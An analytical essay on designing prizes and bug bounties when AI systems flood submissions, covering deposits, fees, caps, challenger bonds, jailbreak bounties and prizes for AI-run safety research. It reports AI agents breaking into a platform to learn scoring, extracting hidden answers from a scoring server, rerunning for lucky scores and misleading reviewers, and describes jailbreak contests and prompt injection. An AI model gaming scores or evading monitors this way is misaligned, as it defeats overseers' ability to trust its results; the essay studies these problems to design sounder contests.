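In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into an outside platform, apparently to learn how the evaluators scored their work. Sponsors should therefore isolate the scoring from the entrants rather than rely on a rule against tampering.

DARPA threatened to disqualify any team that interfered with the competition's infrastructure, and it placed sensors to detect attempts. This gives people a good reason to behave, since they have money and a reputation to lose. It is weaker protection against an AI agent that tries every available route to a higher score, perhaps without its team knowing.

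It is safer to score submissions on a separate machine that the entrant's system cannot reach, as the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős does. That machine should hold the answer key, the scoring code and the other teams' submissions. It also needs protection from the submissions it scores, because a patch, like a Lean project, can contain hostile code.

DARPA could not completely isolate the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge because they needed commercial language models and the files to build each project, so it restricted them to an approved list of connections. The systems also had to submit work and learn whether it had passed the first checks. Someone could break in through any of these connections, and the feedback can leak information even if nobody does. A sponsor can reduce both risks by allowing only a few fixed kinds of message and limiting how many each entrant may send.

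Publishing the scoring rules removes one motive for an attack, because an agent does not need to break in to learn how entries are scored. DARPA published its scoring formulas and shared the scripts it used to identify duplicates, but kept the locations of the planted flaws secret.

### Results with no prepared answer

DARPA could reward flaws it had not planted because a reproducible crash is evidence by itself. But its rules counted only flaws that caused a crash through one of the supplied test programs, so a flaw that let an attacker read private data without causing a crash earned nothing, however dangerous it was. Similarly, a proof assistant can only check statements that someone has already written down.

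Neither method works when the sponsor is paying for a new idea, a useful explanation or a better research question. The sponsor has no hidden answer to compare with the entry, and any score a program could calculate would measure something narrower than what the sponsor wants. A contest can turn part of such a goal into a test, as Chollet did with general reasoning, but entrants will then work on the test instead of the larger goal.

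In a separate track of the ARC Prize, human judges assess papers with ideas about how to solve its puzzles. Alexis Fox and several co-authors won in 2026 with a method that lets a model write code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done. ARC Prize received 708 papers, nearly eight times as many as the year before. Submissions closed on 8 November and the results came out on 4 December, so the judges had 26 days to assess them, or about 27 papers a day.

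## A proposal: deposits, entry fees and pay for finding errors

A sponsor who has to read claims, as the ARC Prize does with its papers, may still be able to discourage bad ones by making them expensive to submit. One way is to require a deposit, which the submitter loses if the sponsor rejects the claim. Unlike DARPA's accuracy penalty, a deposit gives even a newcomer something to lose.

### How large a deposit has to be

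Suppose a claim costs g to produce, the reward is R, the deposit is D and the sponsor will accept the claim with probability p. If the sponsor accepts it, the submitter receives R and gets the deposit back. If not, the submitter loses D. The expected profit is

pR − (1 − p)D − g,

which is positive only if

p > (g + D)/(R + D).

For a reward of $1,000 and a claim that costs $1 to produce, the threshold rises quickly with the deposit.

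| Deposit | Chance of acceptance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| $50 | 4.9% |
| $200 | 16.8% |

If a bounty pays $1,000 and each report costs $1 of work, a person whose reports are right once in 900 attempts still makes money without a deposit. If each report cost $200 of work, that person would have to be right 20% of the time to break even. A deposit of about $250, forfeited when a report is wrong, restores that 20% threshold for reports that cost $1. Cutting the reward is a poor substitute, because the sponsor would have to cut it to $5 to get the same effect.

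The figures from curl suggest that a moderate deposit could have discouraged the flood of reports without discouraging reporting in earlier years. The average reward was about $1,150, so a $100 deposit would have made reporting worthwhile only above a success rate of about 8%. The confirmed rate was above 15% before 2025 and below 5% during the flood.

But people act on the chance they think they have, and many overestimate it. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, while the actual rate was about 25%. Someone that confident would willingly put down $200. A deposit deters people who know they are guessing, but overconfident people may have to lose money a few times before they stop.

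### Large prizes and fallible judges

The same formula shows what happens when judges make mistakes. If a judge accepts worthless claims with probability f, sending them stops paying once

D > (fR − g)/(1 − f).

For a $1 million prize, a judge with a 1% error rate and claims that cost $1,000 each, the deposit has to be about $9,100, because each worthless claim has an expected prize of $10,000. For a $1,000 bounty with the same error rate and $1 claims, a $9 deposit is enough. The required deposit grows almost in proportion to both the prize and the judge's error rate, so a 5% error rate would raise the deposit for the $1 million prize to about $52,000.

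Achim reaches a related result for journals. In an example with two types of researcher, submission fees that depend on a paper's scope can lead to the same decisions as if the editor knew each researcher's type, if papers are easy enough to produce.

Better judging is often a good alternative to a large deposit. If a second panel with the same 1% error rate rereads every accepted claim, and the two panels err independently, a worthless claim wins once in 10,000 attempts. Submitting one is then worth $100 on average, less than the $1,000 it cost to make, so the sponsor needs no deposit. If AI reduces the cost of making a claim to $1, a deposit of about $99 is enough.

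A sponsor that makes thousands of small bounty payments can't afford a second panel for each. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes subjecting a random sample of accepted papers to expensive checks, such as rerunning their code. If the sponsor checked a random half of its accepted reports this way before paying, and the checks caught every mistake, f would fall by half.

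### The cost to honest researchers

In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl would charge people for submitting AI-written junk if it could, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a report and refunding it if the report was proper. He agreed that this would significantly reduce the flow of junk, but thought it was hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such fees, and he wrote that "managing money is painful".

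The practical part of this objection is easier to answer. Some bounties on Cantina, a platform for reporting flaws in blockchain software, already require deposits. Researchers keep a balance of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in their accounts. But Cantina's users are likely to have digital wallets, while someone who finds a bug in curl may not. A larger platform could accept cards or hold back part of a researcher's earlier rewards, but every extra step will put off some people who only want to help.

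Losing these people can cost more than the deposit saves. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models researchers and attackers who race to find the same serious flaws. A deposit or similar burden discourages researchers but does not affect attackers, who never submit reports. In the main example, a heavier burden cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the sponsor's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers win the race more often. If reports are expensive enough to process, the saving on processing outweighs this damage.

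The parameters are illustrative, and the model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of a deposit. In the example, the researchers who remain face less competition, and each one's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A sponsor who tracks average results per researcher would therefore see an improvement while the software becomes less safe. Sponsors should instead track the total number of serious flaws that researchers report.

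Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that sponsors can apply to their own records. The rule has certainly helped if the savings on processing and rewards exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in the number of valid serious reports. Suppose a deposit saves $50,000 and the sponsor receives two fewer such reports. If a breach would cost $20,000, the deposit was worthwhile. If it would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those two flaws.

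### Wrongful rejection and who keeps the money

Honest researchers also lose deposits when the judge is wrong. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and earned nothing, because the reviewers demanded proof that would have required an actual attack. If researchers had to put down a deposit and lost it on any rejection, GitGuardian would have lost money on a correct report.

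Even without mistakes, ordinary rejections are common. The security company Sophos has paid $599,695 for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports to its public bounty, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. If every unpaid report had cost its author $100, researchers would have lost about $575,000, nearly as much as Sophos paid them. Some of those reports probably described real flaws that someone else had already reported, which their authors had no way of knowing.

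Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* therefore separates honest mistakes from abuse. In its example, a researcher deposits $100 and gets it back if the report is valid or if the platform rejects it for an ordinary reason, such as being out of scope. The researcher loses the money for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, and for exaggerating how serious a flaw is. These rules protect honest researchers, but someone has to decide whether a bad report was lazy or mistaken. Penalising AI use also makes little sense now that nearly all good reports involve it. Sponsors could instead rely on facts and keep the deposit only if the attack fails to run or the report cites code that does not exist.

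Deposits also give the sponsor a reason to reject claims. If 1,000 people each lost $9,100 trying to win a $1 million prize, the sponsor would collect $9.1 million, and it would profit most if nobody won. Entrants would have good reason to distrust its decisions. The sponsor can solve this by giving up the money. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires anyone reporting a flaw to "burn", or destroy, a small amount of the blockchain's currency. There are no refunds, so rejecting a report earns the foundation nothing. Other sponsors could send lost deposits to a charity named in advance.

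A fee that everyone pays regardless of the result also removes the sponsor's incentive to reject entries, although the sponsor still benefits from attracting more of them. The journal *Management Science*, run by the professional society INFORMS, charges such a fee. Any surplus goes to the society's publishing programme, according to INFORMS's *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science*.

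A fee and a deposit deter low-quality claims almost equally. With a $1,000 reward, a claim is worth submitting if its chance of being right is above 5.1% with a $50 fee or 4.9% with a $50 deposit. The difference is much larger for good claims. A researcher who is right nine times out of ten loses an average of $5 per report with the deposit and $50 with the fee.

### Researchers without cash and companies with plenty

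Many mathematicians can't afford a deposit of $9,100, even if they would get it back next year. Economics journals have long had a milder form of this problem. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charge for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Of the top 50, 68% charge, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. Many of the journals that charge offer discounts or waivers to authors in poor countries. The survey can't show whether fees improve what authors send, but Fourie cites research in accounting and finance which found that fees narrow the choices of authors with fewer resources.

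*Management Science* exempts authors from low- and lower-middle-income countries from its submission fee, and anyone else in financial difficulty can claim a waiver without giving a reason, according to INFORMS's *Submission Fee FAQ*. Trusting authors in this way works when academics submit under their own names, but someone running a thousand AI agents under invented names could claim a waiver for each one.

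*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that researchers submit each paper with a refundable deposit of points earned by reviewing. They would lose the points if all the reviewers rated the paper poorly. This is fairer than a cash fee to researchers without grants. But AI systems can write reviews too, so the points would be worth little unless somebody checked the reviews.

Well-funded companies pose the opposite problem, because a deposit may be too small for them to notice. OpenAI used several million dollars of computing on its Navier–Stokes proof, even though it did not intend to claim the prize. If a company values the publicity from a successful claim at $10 million, winning a $1 million prize is worth $11 million to it. With a 1% error rate and claims that cost $1,000, the deposit would have to be about $110,000 to discourage worthless claims. That would exclude nearly every individual,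 but the company could easily pay it whenever it thought its chances were good. Sponsors can't use price alone to control how much of their judges' time such a company takes.

### Reputation thresholds and caps

A sponsor can also limit access based on researchers' track records. Sherlock runs contests to find flaws in smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that control money). Since 2023, it has withheld payment from researchers with too few valid reports or too low a percentage of valid reports. Immunefi, another blockchain bounty platform, limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports has earned money. These rules don't require researchers to put up money, but they make it harder for newcomers to start. A good record is also a weaker predictor of the quality of future reports if its owner hands the account over to an AI agent.

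The preprint server arXiv can ban authors for a year if they submit AI-generated material without checking it, TechSpot reports. Losing access is a serious penalty for a working scientist, but it doesn't matter to someone using a throwaway account.

The effects of these rules are hard to measure. Node.js lost its bounty funding about a month after it began turning away newcomers without a track record, so any later fall in junk reports could have come from either change.

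Caps limit how many claims one person can have under review. Apple capped open reports to its bug bounty in August 2026 after unverified AI findings filled its queue, which raised concern about delays to credible reports (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363.

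Lawford compares caps with fees that produce the same number of reviews. Suppose the quality of an author's papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the author may submit only two. The best two of ten papers have an average quality of 0.86, and the best two of a hundred average 0.99. As AI produces more drafts, a cap makes authors more selective, provided they can tell which of their papers are best. There is some evidence that they can, since authors' rankings of their own papers at a major machine-learning conference predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. A cap only requires people to know which of their claims is strongest, while a deposit requires them to know how likely they are to be right, which they judge badly.

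Unlike a cap, a fee lets someone with unusually many good results submit them all. In Lawford's model, the fee does better than the cap if everyone reacts to it in the same way. But in a simple version with ten papers per author and two places, the cap does better once authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by about 15% around the average. The fee also has to rise as papers become easier to produce, to keep the number of reviews constant. Suppose a fifth of authors barely mind paying and everyone else is at least twice as sensitive. Once each author has 20 papers, the fee needed to keep submissions at an average of two per author is so high that the other four fifths submit nothing.

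A cap can't control how many people submit. *California Management Review* introduced fees in September 2026 because its caps had not been enough. But fees at one journal may send authors to another. In Fourie's illustration with five journals, a paper is submitted about 1.9 times if its authors try another journal after half of their rejections, and five times if they always do. A deposit at one bounty sponsor could likewise push junk reports towards sponsors that don't charge.

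| Rule | What it costs honest researchers | How AI operators can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit lost on any rejection | Money tied up, and lost if the judge is wrong | Pay it, if publicity is worth more |
| Deposit lost only for abuse | Money tied up | Make bad claims look careful |
| Non-refundable fee | Payment even for correct claims | Pay it, if publicity is worth more |
| Fee with a waiver on trust | Very little | Claim a waiver for every account |
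| Reputation threshold | Newcomers struggle to get in | Take over an account with a good record |
| Cap on open claims | Productive researchers have to wait | Open more accounts, unless the sponsor checks identities |

The best combination is probably to let each person whose identity the sponsor has verified have one claim under review for free, and to require a deposit for each additional one. A poor researcher with one good proof would pay nothing, while a company with 50 claims under review would have 49 deposits at risk. The sponsor would still need a limit on claims under review, because deposits don't increase the number of expert judges.

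### Paying challengers to find errors

Even with fewer bad claims, someone has to find the mistakes in the rest. A sponsor can pay outsiders to do this. It publishes each claim and accepts it provisionally, and anyone who thinks the claim is wrong can post a bond and point out the error. If the panel agrees, the challenger gets the bond back plus a reward from the claimant's deposit; otherwise the challenger loses the bond. If no challenge succeeds before the deadline, the sponsor pays the claimant. The panel therefore has to read only the disputed passages.

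Blockchain systems already settle some disputes this way. UMA, a service that prediction markets use to settle bets, accepts a proposed answer unless somebody posts a bond to dispute it. If somebody does, holders of UMA's currency vote. In Arbitrum, a system that processes transactions for Ethereum, two sides that disagree about a long computation repeatedly narrow the disagreement until a single step remains. Ethereum can check that step with little computation.

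A challenger to a written proof could do much the same by naming the first line that fails, as Landau's students did on their printed forms. Some errors are then easy to confirm, for example if the challenger supplies a counterexample or a Lean proof that the disputed lemma is false. If a step is merely missing, the panel could give the claimant 30 days to prove that step in Lean.

A draft of Sherlock's contest rules, *Potential judging setup*, proposed making all submitted findings public for three days of judging and setting aside 5% of the contest's cost for judging, or $3,750 for a $75,000 contest. It also mentioned a possible deposit of 20 USDC from each competitor, "so people have something to lose".

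Challengers will read a claim only if they expect to earn more than the reading costs. As deposits deter bad claims, challengers have less reason to look for the few that remain, unless the reward for finding one rises. Suppose reading a claim takes $600 worth of time, and a reader finds the error in half of flawed claims. If 85% of claims are flawed, the reward for a successful challenge has to be at least about $1,400. If deposits have worked well and only 5% are flawed, the reward has to be at least $24,000.

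The sponsor can't offer a $24,000 reward, because someone could submit a deliberately wrong claim, lose a $9,100 deposit, and collect the larger reward by challenging the claim from a second account. The reward must therefore be smaller than the deposit. Even then, a claimant who expects to lose can use a second account to recover part of the deposit. If losing the deposit has to cost the claimant $9,100 to be effective, and $1,400 of it goes to the challenger, the sponsor should set the deposit at about $10,500.

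When most claims are sound, the sponsor has to pay people for checking as well as for finding errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes small payments to reviewers for checks they can support with evidence, which independent judges would assess. Reviewers would not earn more for agreeing with an AI system's recommendation. A sponsor could also mix in some claims with known errors and stop paying reviewers who repeatedly miss them.

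### When AI systems are the challengers

AI systems could make challenges practical by lowering the cost of reading claims. If a reading costs $5 instead of $600 and is just as effective, a $200 reward is enough even when only 5% of claims are flawed. Companies and hobbyists could run their systems on every new prize claim within hours.

They could produce false challenges just as quickly. When the Ethereum Foundation used AI agents to look for flaws in its network's software, the agents found a bug that could crash part of the network remotely. But most of the work went into separating real findings from false ones that looked real, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug*. A panel facing thousands of plausible objections to a proof would have the same difficulty.

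Bonds deter false challenges just as deposits deter false claims. If the reward is $1,400, a false challenge costs $1 to write and the panel wrongly upholds 2% of them, a bond of about $28 makes false challenges unprofitable. A bond high enough to pay for judging is better. If each challenge takes two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, a $200 bond means that 1,000 false challenges bring in the $200,000 needed to judge them. The sponsor still has to find 2,000 hours of expert time before the deadline, so it should combine duplicate challenges and allow each verified person only one open challenge at a time.

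A rival may gain more from a successful challenge than the challenger's reward. If the rival's own claim would win a $1 million prize once the current one falls, even a 2% chance that a false challenge succeeds is worth $20,000. The bond would have to be about $20,400 to deter the challenge, which few honest readers could afford. Asking a second panel to confirm any successful challenge would reduce the necessary bond to about $400, if the panels make their mistakes independently. The sponsor could also require all challenges within one fixed period, so that rivals can't delay payment indefinitely.

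When AI challengers find no errors, the result is harder to interpret. A careful claimant will already have run the leading models on the proof and corrected whatever they found. Any remaining errors are then ones those models tend to miss, so a thousand more readings by the same models add little evidence that the proof is correct. Planted errors don't solve this if the sponsor uses similar models to write them. For a large prize, the sponsor should still pay at least one specialist to read the whole argument, even if nobody has challenged it.

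## Bounties and prizes for AI safety work

Readers who doubt a written proof can ask for a formal version and check it with Lean. No comparable check exists for the claim that an AI model is safe. A sponsor who pays people to show that a model's safeguards fail can check their claims by repeating the attacks. But a claim that some method makes a model safe also covers situations nobody has tried, so no program or panel of judges can settle it. AI companies have run many bounties for failures, but prizes for safety research have been harder to judge.

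### Paying people to break safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives help it is supposed to refuse. Most of the larger bounties pay for universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole set of forbidden questions. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new ones in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody succeeded.

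In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack an improved version and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day contest.

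A program first graded the answers by asking Claude to compare each one with an answer from a model without safeguards and decide whether the two shared enough detail. The grader refused to judge about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if graded again, and it regraded the work of two people who had been stuck on the last question.

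Staff then had to decide which of the four successful jailbreaks were universal. One clearly was. Another was borderline, because its author had fed the model parts of one answer and reworked the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two didn't meet the contest's definition. Anthropic still paid all four entrants, $55,000 in total, including $25,000 for the two who had won neither of the announced prizes. A sponsor could not afford to be this generous if automated entrants submitted hundreds of near misses.

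OpenAI has offered a fixed reward for one kind of partial success. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. It repeated the offer for GPT-5 a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions and made awards for partial wins discretionary. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

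Applicants to the private programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Selecting participants limits the number of submissions, whatever tools the participants use. Secrecy is reasonable when a successful entry shows how to extract dangerous information, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company fairly treated an entry that almost succeeded.

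### Public bounties and automated entrants

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of serious safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together. One example of such a risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message to hijack someone's AI agent. Jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language are out of scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and suggest a fix. OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws, up to $172,000 since November, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

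A hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety bug bounty, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AI models' responses to the same input vary, so the grader has to run each attack repeatedly. If the grader runs it ten times and requires five successes, an attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing. Someone who submitted ten such attacks would have an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the grader ran each attack 40 times and required 20 successes, fewer than 1% would pass. The extra runs need only computer time, so a sponsor expecting automated submissions should use the longer test.

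Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws allows AI-written reports but requires a working demonstration. Under its May 2026 rules on HackerOne, the company may close false or purely theoretical reports from AI systems and scanners without paying for them. It takes jailbreak reports at a separate address.

Gray Swan, which tests AI models for their developers, sets stricter rules for its public contests. The contest it opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 for prompt injection attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a human participant must operate each AI agent under test. Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The models run in simulated environments that the company monitors for escapes. Requiring a human operator is mainly a safety measure, but it also makes it harder to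 enter with a thousand unattended agents.

### When a working bypass barely matters

Reproducing a jailbreak shows that it works, but not how much harm it could do. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone.

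According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), tests then showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass was real, but attackers could get the same results elsewhere. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after more than two weeks. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more requests that are harmless.

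Afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. They add the scores to get a provisional level. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it.

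The scale could help a sponsor set rewards for partial successes, but its first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. A jailbreak that revealed a serious vulnerability before anyone knew about it would score high, but it would score 0 once every scanner could detect the flaw. The sponsor should therefore compare the jailbreak with the tools available on the day the report arrived, or the submitter could lose money while waiting for a verdict. A company rating jailbreaks of its own model also benefits from finding them minor, so an outside panel should hear appeals.

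Graders should always repeat a claimed jailbreak themselves, because anyone can write a convincing transcript. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and determined that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

### Why safety is harder to prove than failure

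A submitter needs only one example to show that a safeguard can fail, even if every other attack fails. In the February 2025 contest, Anthropic could check the winning jailbreak by using it to ask the model the eight questions and reading the answers.

A contrasting case is Anthropic's (2025) assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the people using it, published as a pilot for the arguments Anthropic expects to need for more capable models. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. It examined nine ways the model's actions could lead to catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed the argument. They could look for gaps, but they could not run a test to prove the argument right, because there might be a tenth way that nobody had thought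 of.

Additional testing gives less assurance than one might expect. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers made 198,000 attempts to break a newer system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. By a standard statistical rule, 198,000 attempts without a success give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1 in 66,000. At just below that rate, a million automated attempts would still produce about 15 universal jailbreaks. The rule also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, whereas attackers look for methods that nobody has tried. The danger of relying on such a result is clear from the earlier bounty, where more than 3,000 hours of attacks on the prototype found no universal jailbreak, but a similar effort against the improved version found one.

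Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI-run research could make this problem worse. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Many of its tasks have no clear test of success, and both people and AI systems will make mistakes in them that go unnoticed. An overall judgement of a model's safety has to combine many pieces of this research, and the paper warns that the result could be badly misleading even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

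Safety studies by different AI systems are not independent. AI systems that do research share training data and methods, so they may also share blind spots. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong in one case in 100,000. If all five rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, they will all be wrong in one case in ten. A sponsor that paid for each study separately could find all five competent and still reach the wrong conclusion.

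### Two research prizes from 2022

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize dealt with an asymmetry of this kind by paying for ideas that fell short of a solution. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, ran it in early 2022. The ELK problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In the center's example, an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have noticed the theft, but if its training rewarded answers that looked right to people, it may have learned to describe what the camera shows.

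Entrants proposed training methods, and the judges tried to imagine a case where each one would fail. The center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, and the judges published counterexamples to the main types of proposal. The problem was still open in 2025, when *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* noted that an approach by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio did not fully solve it either.

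This method of judging needs experts who can invent counterexamples. If AI systems had submitted a hundred times as many proposals, and each had taken an hour to judge, judging them all would have taken one person at the center about ten years. AI systems could help look for counterexamples, though someone would have to check whether the counterexamples made sense.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began later that year, had a more measurable goal. Its organisers wanted tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, because such tasks might reveal problems that would grow as models improved. Entrants submitted sets of test questions, which the organisers ran on models of different sizes. Reviewers judged how important and surprising the results were. The organisers received more than 90 entries over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry won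 the $100,000 grand prize or a $20,000 second prize.

The winners' measurements were sound, but most of the trends did not last. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tested the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute. Performance kept falling with model size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. The organisers had paid for evidence about the models available at the time. To learn about future models, they would have had to hold back some of the prize money until those models existed.

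### AI agents that do safety research for a score

Prizes for safety research done by AI systems are still mostly an idea, but two Anthropic experiments in 2026 give a good indication of how the entrants would behave. In the first, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents a problem about supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. As a small-scale version, the agents had to train a strong model using only answers from a weaker one, which were often wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

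PGR = (new model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher, and 1 means the weak teacher's mistakes did no damage. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents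 found new ones after each repair.

Limiting submissions did not help much, because under any practical limit the agents used their submissions more carefully. The tricks disappeared only when the researchers allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Hiding some test data was not enough either, because some shortcuts in the mathematics and programming questions also worked on the harder questions kept back for testing.

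Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on different tasks. The better one, developed on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, also worked on mathematics and programming. The other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, within the margin of error, though they suspect they applied the method badly. A sponsor who had paid $100,000 for the original score would have paid for a method that showed no clear improvement in that test.

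### A stricter test, and what it caught

The second experiment, published in August, had much better protection. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests, and failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero.

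Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. A separate machine did the scoring. The researchers saved one further test for the end and never showed it to the agents. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

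For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained models in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are much better than April's, although the problems were different too.

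A second AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 cases the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. But the agents made little effort to hide this behavior, and Anthropic notes that future models may not reveal cheating in their reasoning.

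The check on general abilities was also weaker than it sounds, because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed. A prize with the same rule could pay for a method that made a model noticeably less useful.

Comparisons with people need care for similar reasons. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. The highest of that many noisy scores is partly due to luck, as it is with repeated entries to a hidden test, so a sponsor should retest the winner on new questions before paying.

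In a final test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains would survive extensive further training, which a buyer would want to know.

### Which payment rules would have worked

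Sponsors could pay only after someone else has repeated the result, or after it has passed a secret test. The two experiments suggest what each rule would catch.

| Problem | Repeating the work on the same test | Secret test with similar questions | Secret test on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky random starting point | Yes, if the repeat uses new ones | Yes | Yes |
| Answers extracted from the scoring server | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
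| Shortcut in the questions | No | Not always | Usually |
| No gain on a production model | No | No | Only if the test uses such a model |

Each training run in the August experiment took half an hour on one processor, so repeating all 1,601 attempts would take only about 800 processor-hours. But if the test is flawed, a second team that uses it will confirm the same flawed result. The sponsor should pay the second team to try the method on tasks and models it chooses, and pay the same fee whether or not the method works.

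Holding back part of the reward gives time for these tests, but the first instalment has to be small. Suppose a prize is worth $100,000, an entry costs $18,000 to produce, as in the April experiment, and a method that only exploits the first test has a 5% chance of passing a later one. If the sponsor pays 30% immediately, an entrant with that method can expect $33,500 and makes a profit. If the sponsor pays 10%, the same entrant can expect only $14,500 and loses money, while an entrant with a sound method and a 60% chance of passing the later test can still expect $64,000.

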